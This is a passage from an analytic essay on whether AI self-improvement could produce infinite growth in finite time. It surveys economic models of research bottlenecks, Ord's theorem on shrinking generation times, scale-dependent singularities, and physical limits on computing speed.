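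Both results fail if the elasticity is below 1. Thorstad's bottleneck, with its tenfold limit, is the case of shoes. In general, if a share α of research tasks is automated and σ is the elasticity between tasks, unlimited machine labour can multiply research by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this ceiling and uses an elasticity of 0.61. Automating half the tasks then allows at most a 6-fold gain, and automating 90% allows at most about a 370-fold gain. Partial substitution therefore raises the ceiling greatly but does not remove it.

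Cunningham and colleagues, citing Benjamin Jones (2025), write that when people remain necessary for part of the research, each addition of computing power for artificial researchers helps less than the last. They give "taste", or judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, as an example of what AI agents might lack.

### Whether experiments run short of compute

Machines might learn to do everything a human researcher does and still need to test their ideas, which in AI research takes compute. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportion, so that more of one can't replace the other, self-improvement through software alone will stall when millions of artificial researchers are waiting for the same chips.

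Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor. If it is above 1, a runaway loop needs only the usual condition that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below λ, the returns to research effort. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. With a negative β, however, a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

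One study tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with experiments should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that cannot should keep the ratio nearly the same. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes.

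They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Realistic tests may have to grow as models do, so progress could depend on the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest model. On this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

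The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because they had only one report of the ratio, for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it nearly fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

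Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume an intermediate elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and compute, and attribute about two-thirds of research effort to compute. If compute stays fixed, only the remaining third grows with the number of artificial researchers. This cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would test the assumed elasticity directly.

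Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. They add that researchers can learn from small tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also argue that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, because they would catch mistakes in advance and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear.

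The first reply works only if the necessary size of an experiment stays fixed. If it grows along with the best models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, efficiency gains do not help, because they increase the effective compute for tests and for the largest model by the same factor. The argument about small tests is stronger, but it has to hold for new kinds of ideas and not only for larger versions of old ones.

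Even a moderate bottleneck could leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an elasticity of about 0.83. If compute K and thinking L have equal weights, research effort is

(½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5).

As L approaches infinity, its term falls to zero, leaving K multiplied by 2⁵ = 32. In the essay's example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers therefore speeds up software progress by at most about 30 times. The essay is responding to Epoch AI's argument for bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects the inputs to be complementary because this is common elsewhere in the economy, but it also notes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

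A further difficulty with treating software as a separate loop is that the gains from better algorithms may depend on the amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute T multiplied by whichever is smaller, T or the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then help only until their quality reaches T, and after that a laboratory with fixed hardware gains nothing from them. The evidence may still be compatible with a separate software loop. Compute was growing, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale, and they might have found others if they had needed them.

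### How fast automation has to advance

A human bottleneck imposes a fixed ceiling only if the human share of the work stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli works out the required pace for AI research on fixed hardware.

The model separates progress in efficiency, the amount of research a given quantity of compute can do on tasks AI already performs, from progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can perform. Simpler models merge the two, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

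Suppose that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes automated research η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Without duplicated work, growth becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

η > β and μ > (1 − σ)β.

The condition on η is the old one, that the supply of machine labour must grow faster than the difficulty of the research. The condition on μ makes the ceiling rise fast enough. With β = 1 and σ = 0.61, each doubling of technology has to remove at least 24% of the tasks that still need people. If tasks were perfect complements (σ = 0), it would have to remove at least half of them.

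The explosion stops if either condition fails. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks. The explosion does not require full automation at any date, and people can keep a share of the work forever, provided that it shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability from METR data and the returns for efficiency from published figures. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. However, the 95% ranges, 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, both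 include values below 1. In simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred 49% of the time.

The 49% is not the odds of infinite change, because the model keeps η, μ and β constant at every level of technology and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion by themselves. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the answer.

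### A threshold that AI companies could measure

Tadepalli's calculation starts with tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) ask how much an improvement in today's AI speeds up research on the next improvement. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and use their estimate that research on AI software has returns of about 1.

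Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's capability score. With returns of 1, the next gain of that size requires 2.7 times as much research effort. To sustain the pace of improvement, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI, over a period in which the company's models improved by about 16 points since its coding agent first appeared. That is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high. At 9%, a 6.5-point improvement would multiply research effort by about 1.8, well short of the 2.7 needed.

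By this estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the contribution of each point has been rising. Passing 15% would not establish that change will become infinite in finite time, because Cunningham and colleagues use the threshold for acceleration that sustains itself at present, and they expect its strength to change.

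Returns to AI research could diminish if progress is uneven. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total would only halve. Training efficiency would improve rapidly and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

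Progress could also be too narrow to matter much outside the laboratory. AI systems might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is hard to check. The software loop could then accelerate without speeding up the rest of the economy.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. It is the extra research productivity that a small improvement brings, multiplied by the share that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and divided by β, the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below. In the simplest case, where machines do all the research and the whole improvement carries over to the next system,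 the number equals 1/β.

The share that gets through can be small even if AI does excellent research, for instance if people take months to check it. Spending more money or adding more researchers speeds up progress but does not by itself change the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop has passed the threshold, and a loop that has just passed it may look like ordinary growth for a while.

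Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two of them each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other. Neither would run away alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Estimates for a single laboratory can therefore miss an acceleration in the whole field.

Burtsev also drops the assumption that β is constant, on which every infinite result here depends. In the basic version of the model, a given approach to AI has a limit, and research becomes harder without bound as systems get close to it. The reproduction number then falls towards zero, however strong the feedback was earlier. In the most extreme scenario, the time from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, and progress still slows down afterwards. A new approach could raise the limit and start another burst of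 progress. Infinite change would then require researchers to keep finding new approaches forever, at an ever faster rate.

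## The least time a round of improvement can take

Even if ideas never become too hard to find and no input ever runs short, infinite change in finite time still requires step 5, that no part of a round needs a minimum time. The growth equations in the previous sections, including those of Davidson and colleagues, cannot test this step because they contain no rounds. In dA/dt = kA^r, every small gain speeds up the research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes rounds and finds that an infinite result depends mainly on how quickly they get shorter, and surprisingly little on how much each one adds.

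### How fast growth must be without rounds

Ord starts from a more general equation,

dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive, so that growth never stops. While A rises by a small amount dA, a time of dA/f(A) passes. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, A passes every finite level before the date t*. If it is infinite, A is finite at every date. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the same integral in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, where they call it the Osgood condition.

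For f(A) = kA^r, the total is finite exactly when r is above 1. One might conclude that all growth faster than exponential leads to infinity, but this is an accident of using powers. Consider

dA/dt = A log A,

with the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also passes every number, though extremely slowly. For a starting level above 1 the solution is

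A = A₀^(e^t),

a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Kurzweil, as Ord notes, thought this equation more plausible than one with an exponent above 1, because it avoids the infinity. It could hold if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they benefit slightly from each other's work.

If u = log A, the equation dA/dt = A log A becomes du/dt = u, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm, as in dA/dt = A(log A)², gives du/dt = u². This is hyperbolic growth, and both u and A become infinite in finite time. Moravec found both results in 2003 with a computer algebra program, using 1 + log x in place of log x. He then multiplied by the logarithm of the logarithm as well, which gave a triple exponential that stays finite at any finite time. Raising that last factor to any power above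 1 made the solution infinite in finite time again. He kept adding layers of logarithms, and wondered about a function with infinitely many of them, "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, but in continuous equations this happens only in a very narrow range of conditions. Even slightly diminishing returns would push a real process out of that range. Ord would treat this case as a minor detail if research really were continuous.

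### Rounds of fixed length

Most feedback in the physical world comes in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes this well enough because the steps are short, but a training run or a new generation of chips takes months or years.

Suppose that every round takes one year and adds f(A) to the current level:

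A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the stepwise version gives yearly values of 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The results differ because the stepwise version compounds once a year and the continuous version compounds constantly. The same change has a much smaller effect on bank interest, where $1 at 100% grows to $2 in a year if the bank adds the interest once, and to $2.72 if it adds the interest continuously.

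If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, even stronger feedback cannot produce infinite change in finite time. With f(A) = e^A, the third round takes A to about 3 × 10¹⁹, and later values are towers of exponentials, but each value is finite and only finitely many rounds fit in before a given date.

This makes the doubling time a poor guide. In the sequence above, the average doubling time within a round falls from a year in the first round to 34 days in the fifth and 17 days in the sixth, roughly halving every round. Each round still takes a year but brings more doublings than the last, and nobody can use any of them until the year is over. The halving series is different because each round is a single doubling, which the machines start using as soon as it is complete. Ord therefore separates the doubling time from the generation time and shows that only the generation time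 can decide whether growth becomes infinite.

### When shrinking rounds add up to a finite time

Let T_n be the length of round n, and let ΔA_n be the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite at a definite date if and only if

Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = ∞.

For infinite change to happen in finite time, the round times must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit endless steps into a short time. The gains must also add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

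The proof has three cases. If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so A stays finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A never rises above its starting level plus that sum, however many rounds take place. If the round times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish before the date Σ T_n, and A passes every finite level before then.

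Step 5 is therefore too weak as it stands, because rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on have no minimum length but still add up to an infinite time.

If rounds shorten too slowly, even enormous gains per round cannot make A infinite in finite time. For example, if round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, then within 25 months A grows from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. It never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

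Suppose instead that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After about 50 years the machines have completed about 10³⁰ rounds, and A has risen by only about 70. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years, but their gains have no finite sum, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time. The hundredth round is less than 5% shorter in this example than in the other.

Moravec (1999) had reached the same threshold by considering the speed of successive machines. He assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge W at a rate proportional to their speed V. If V = W, growth is exponential. If V = W², which would follow if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rose in proportion to knowledge, V becomes infinite in finite time. This surprised Moravec, who had expected tamer growth.

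Suppose every round adds one unit of knowledge and takes the same amount of work. A machine s times as fast finishes its round in 1/s of the time. If successive machines run at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the round times again have no finite sum. If they run at speeds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the round times add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, times the length of the first round. With a first round of two years, speed becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. That is sooner than the four years of the halving series, because the speeds 1, 4, 9, 16 are higher at first than 1, 2, 4, 8.

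The same nested logarithms as before lie between these cases. For the total time to be finite, the speed of the nth machine must grow slightly faster than n log n log(log n)…, with as many factors as one likes. If round n takes 1/(n log n) years, counting from n = 2, the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds fit into little more than six years, but the total time grows without limit as the rounds continue. The border is so fine that no measurement could show which side a real laboratory is on. Whether rounds have a minimum length at all is more likely to be answerable.

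### Where the halving series leads

The halving series meets both of Ord's conditions on paper. The table shows what this requires if the first doubling takes two years.

| Doubling | Time it may take | Distance light covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | 17 hours | 18 billion km |
| 21st | 1 minute | 18 million km |
| 31st | 0.06 seconds | 17,600 km |
| 41st | 57 microseconds | 17 km |
| 51st | 56 nanoseconds | 17 m |
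| 61st | 55 picoseconds | 1.6 cm |

In the 31st round, a designer in California cannot send a question to a chip factory in Taiwan and get an answer before the next computer has to be running. In the 41st, everything involved must fit into a city. By the 61st, light cannot cross a large chip in the time available for designing, building and starting its successor. Packing the operation more tightly allows only a few more rounds, because the distance light can travel in the time available halves with each one.

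Present rounds of improvement take far longer than the minimum set by the speed of light. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor showed why generation time matters, but *Why AI may not foom* objects that it offers little insight into how long self-improvement would take. Ord gives rough figures for different improvement loops. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Redesigning an agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds.

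Some of these loops have firmer numbers. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a training run for a leading model at about three months and the gap between such models at one to two years, so training took up at most about a quarter of the round. Chip design takes longer. A typical leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design, and OpenAI's Jalapeño took nine. Ord gives no length for post-training, the shorter stages that refine a model after pretraining, but he names it as one of the rounds most worth tracking.

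The argument still fails even though some rounds can be very short. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve for a while, but Ord thinks it very unlikely to take off if its underlying model stays the same. A better model needs more training, and training on much faster chips has to wait until those chips are made. As the gains from each quick loop run out, further progress depends on a slower one.

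### What a minimum round time does to the curve

If rounds of improvement have a minimum length, the halving series turns into ordinary exponential growth and speed never becomes infinite. The length of that minimum still makes a large difference. Suppose that rounds halve in length until they reach three months and then stay there, so that speed doubles every three months. Computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and 512 times as fast at the end of year five. If the minimum is one week instead, they are 128 times as fast shortly before the end of year four and about 10¹⁸ times as fast at the end of year five.

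Ord finds a similar course plausible for AI in general and divides it into four phases. Growth is at first exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth becomes super-exponential, and a hyperbola may fit part of this phase well. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again if each round still multiplies A by the same factor, but the curve is much steeper than in the first phase. Finally, A approaches some ceiling, which makes the whole curve S-shaped.

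This sequence seems likely, but others are possible. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. A low ceiling could also end the growth before the rounds reached their minimum length, and then the fast exponential would never appear.

### The case for continuous models

Someone who prefers continuous equations could object that laboratories do not work in tidy rounds. Researchers change their methods while a training run is under way, and many loops overlap, so progress may look smooth from outside. Ord considers an equation that fits this description,

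dA/dt = f(A(t − T)),

in which the growth rate today depends on the level a time T ago. If T is fixed, there is still no infinity. For the next T years, the right-hand side depends only on levels that A has already reached, all of them finite, so A is finite at the end of that period as well. Repeating the argument covers every later date. Smoothness therefore makes no difference as long as there is a shortest delay between making an improvement and doing research with it.

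The better defence is that the delay itself keeps shrinking. Forethought worked this out for software in a note on retraining, published more than a year before Ord's paper. When a training method becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can use the gain to train an equally good model in half the time. By the note's median estimate, software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Halving the length of training runs as well takes one more doubling, for a total of six, so progress still accelerates, but a little more slowly. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would be enough, retraining raises the number to two, which slows the acceleration much more.

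The note also includes simple spreadsheet models that start when AI has automated all AI research. In one case, software efficiency becomes infinite after about 5 months if new methods take effect at once. If the machines must retrain, it takes about 16 months when training runs start at 100 days, and about 10 months when they start at 30 days.

These results do not conflict with Ord's theorem. In the analysis with five and six doublings, each round is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the total time is finite. The spreadsheets have no separate rounds, because the machines retrain continuously and each better method improves the training in progress. In both cases the infinity depends on assuming there is no minimum delay, which is the point in dispute. Forethought does not expect a real infinity either, and notes that retraining could be a far greater obstacle if laboratories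 cannot spread a run over enough chips to shorten it.

The note does show that the minimum may matter less than Ord suggests. If each halving of the training run takes six doublings of software efficiency, a three-month run shrinks to 11 days only after 18 doublings, when software is about 260,000 times as efficient. Software might well reach the limits of its hardware before the length of a training run became the main obstacle. In the aggressive scenario, each halving takes only two doublings, so the run would shrink to 17 hours after 14 doublings, and a minimum time would become an obstacle much earlier.

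Jafari and colleagues start from a model with rounds, then let the time between updates go to zero to get continuous equations. They correctly find that a growth exponent above 1 makes A infinite in finite time in those equations, but this can't happen if the time between updates is fixed. Continuous models remain useful while rounds are short compared with the time A takes to change much. They are least reliable just before A becomes infinite, when it changes enormously within a round of any fixed length.

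### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

Suppose that some measure of AI capability is growing at 10% a month at the end of the first month, 20% at the end of the second and 30% at the end of the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After two years it is about three trillion times its starting level, but it is finite at every date. If the middle rate were 15% instead of 20%, the three rates would fit a curve that becomes infinite at the end of the fourth month. That difference is smaller than the likely error in any present measure of capability, so these rates alone can't establish a date at which growth becomes infinite.

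Better measurements would not remove the difficulty, because the blow-up condition and the two sums in Ord's theorem depend on every level A will ever reach. Changing the first thousand rounds in any way, as long as they stay finite, would not affect whether the sums converge. The current speed of progress therefore cannot establish or rule out an infinity later.

Jafari and colleagues propose a test based on elasticity, the percentage by which the growth rate dA/dt rises when capability rises by 1%. If elasticity stays above 1 while no resource limit constrains growth, they count this as evidence for a runaway. Ord agrees that it is some evidence, but the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 shows that it is weak. Each year's gain is the square of the level at the start of that year, so the measured elasticity is always exactly 2, yet the sequence never becomes infinite.

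The length of the rounds would be more informative, because a loop cannot produce infinite change in finite time while its rounds are not getting shorter. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

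## What could become infinite, and the physical limits

Ord's theorem applies to any quantity that grows round by round. Hutter defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time", so a forecast of infinite change should name an observable quantity. An infinite value makes little sense for several of the usual candidates.

Computing speed, measured in operations per second, is the clearest case. An infinitely fast computer would carry out infinitely many operations in one second. Logic doesn't rule this out, so whether it is possible depends on physics.

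The number of machine researchers is also a count, but each one needs memory and power. Hutter distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever better computers until no better computer is possible. In an outward explosion, ever more matter turns into computers of fixed quality until the reachable matter runs out.

Most models of software progress use efficiency, which is how much less computation a task takes than it once did. Infinite efficiency would mean doing the task with no computation. But a program has to carry out at least one operation, so one that takes 10²⁵ operations today can become at most 10²⁵ times as efficient.

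Intelligence may have a maximum by definition. Hutter uses a formal measure, ranging from 0 to 1, that averages an agent's expected success over all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The best possible agent, AIXI, has the top score, although no real computer could run it. Tic-tac-toe has a similar limit on a small scale, since no player can improve on perfect play.

The number of inventions per year could become infinite only if there were a rule for what counts as a separate invention. Even then, N bits can describe at most 2^N different designs, so endless new designs would need unlimited memory. People would also have to build the designs. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* accepts that AI might improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but questions whether radical new technologies need only more and better workers.

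Social change has no unit of measurement. We can say that the nineteenth century changed Europe more than the ninth did, but not that it changed Europe 40 times as much. Calling social change "infinite" adds nothing definite to calling it "more than anyone can follow".

### Infinities that depend on the scale

Even a well-defined ability can have several natural scales. In chess, a lead of D Elo points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so if a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year.

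The choice of scale affects whether growth counts as exponential, but not whether it becomes infinite by a definite date. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a finite-time singularity, so does the other.

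The same improvement can be finite when measured as a percentage and infinite when measured on a scale with no upper limit. Suppose that a machine fails on 10% of its tasks and that the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises from 90% to 95% after five months, 99% after nine and 100% after ten. Meanwhile, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 20, then to 100, and then to infinity. This average follows the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = kA² exactly, but it becomes infinite after ten months only because the machine stops making mistakes.

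METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves similarly. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its horizon is then about 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon is about 690 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas. A longer horizon also wouldn't necessarily make research rounds shorter, because it measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work. METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons.

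Ord describes such cases using a distinction from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which the equations became infinite at the event horizon. Decades later, physicists established that this was a coordinate singularity, caused by the way Schwarzschild had labelled points in space and time. The infinity at the centre is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes. (The essential singularities of pure mathematics, which von Neumann may have had in mind, are unrelated.) The infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity. Hutter constructs another for chess, in which a program's skill I rises steadily to the perfect score of 1 and 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite.

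Rescaling can also make an infinite quantity look finite. If A is computing speed, 1 − 1/A only reaches 1 when A becomes infinite. A bounded scale is therefore not enough to make an infinity harmless. That depends on what would happen in the world, and infinite computing speed would mean infinitely many physical events in a finite time.

### The energy limit on speed

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the maximum possible speed of a one-kilogram computer. To carry out an operation, a physical system must move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which depends on the system's average energy E above its lowest possible energy.

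*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. Let S be the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t. It is 1 at first and 0 once the two states are fully distinguishable. An inequality for the cosine leads to

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where h is Planck's constant, and Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S is 0, both parts are 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. An operation therefore takes at least h/(4E), and a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't help, because each of them then works more slowly.

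By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. He argued from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that telling apart two energy levels that differ by ΔE takes at least h/ΔE. This gives a mass m a maximum rate of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that physicists have largely disputed the derivation. Lloyd explains that the uncertainty principle limits how quickly a state can change, not how quickly someone can measure its energy.

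To reach Lloyd's figure, a computer must turn all of its mass into energy that does useful work. If it also uses all the memory that fits into a litre, about 10³¹ bits, it is a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. It must make fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, and removing those errors alone would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. For ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

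Limited energy alone may not put a ceiling on computing speed. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed theoretical quantum systems whose speed per unit of energy grows without limit as the computation gets longer. Jordan concludes that proving a ceiling also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Known physics appears to provide both, so the result makes the exact ceiling less certain but doesn't make infinite speed plausible. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still uses the energy limit, and adds that quantum computers reach it if one counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their logic gates.

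### Heat, and computing without erasing

Another limit concerns energy use. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 and 1) become one. The basic laws of physics never merge two states, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum is

kT ln 2 per erased bit,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It applies to slow erasure, and erasing a bit faster takes more.

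Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. A joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures, and a calculation with 8-bit numbers needs roughly ten, so a computer can do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ such calculations per joule. Chips at the time did about 10¹³, which leaves room for a gain of about 3 million times. With a fixed power supply, this also limits a computer's speed.

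A computer need not erase anything. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so one can always recover the input from the output. AND loses information, because three pairs of inputs all give 0. But a gate with three inputs and three outputs can compute AND and still keep enough information to run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that such reversible steps are enough for any computation. The machine can work out an answer, copy it, and then undo the intermediate steps, and this process has no minimum amount of heat.

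In theory, reversible computing could dissipate far less energy per operation than Landauer's limit. Its speed would still be finite, because the limit of 4E/h operations per second also applies to reversible steps. Real machines also make errors, and Lloyd notes that correcting them still requires erasing bits.

### Spreading out at the speed of light

If each kilogram has a maximum computing speed, a computer can still grow by taking in more matter. But nothing travels faster than light, so after t years the machines can have reached matter at most t light years away. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within that distance grows as t³. The exponent r in the growth equation is then 2/3, below the 1 of exponential growth, so each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before.

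The nearest star beyond the Sun is slightly more than four light years away, so the halving series would end before the first probe arrived. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but going from one star to all of them is only 37 doublings, and collecting them would take tens of thousands of years.

Because computing speed per kilogram and reachable mass are both finite, total computing speed is finite at every date. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the energy limit to the whole universe and found that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

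### How close the halving series gets

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chip and its housing weigh about a kilogram, Lloyd's figure is 5.4 × 10³⁵ times higher, or just under 119 doublings away. A chip ten times as fast would be only about three doublings closer. Lloyd's operations are not quite the same as the chip's, since one calculation on a chip involves thousands of transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists the H100 as having 80 billion transistors and running at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, which leaves 105 doublings.

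At one doubling every two years, 119 doublings would take almost 240 years. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, starting from two years, all 119 would fit within four years. The table shows how many doublings could occur before growth reached various limits.

| Ceiling | Room above a recent chip | Doublings completed | Time left before the end of year four |
|---|---|---|---|
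| Present type of chip, fixed power | about 200 times | 7 | 11 days |
| Landauer's limit, fixed power | about 3 million times | 21 | 1 minute |
| Ordinary matter, 1 kg | 10²⁵ times | 83 | 10⁻¹⁷ seconds |
| Lloyd's ultimate computer, 1 kg | 5 × 10³⁵ times | 118 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ seconds |

The last interval is about one ten-thousandth of the time light takes to cross a proton, and a minimum time per round would stop the series long before then. But the table also shows that the maximum speed has little effect on the date. Raising it from 200 times today's speed to 5 × 10³⁵ times prolongs the growth by only 11 days.

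### Nearer ceilings

The 200-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated how efficient the present type of silicon chip can become. They added up the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging the wires between them and through leakage. The wires are a particular problem because their losses per unit of length hardly fall as chips shrink. Placing the wires further apart would reduce the losses, but signals would then have further to travel, and even light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach this limit in about 21 years. The estimate leaves out reversible designs, which would require substantially different hardware.

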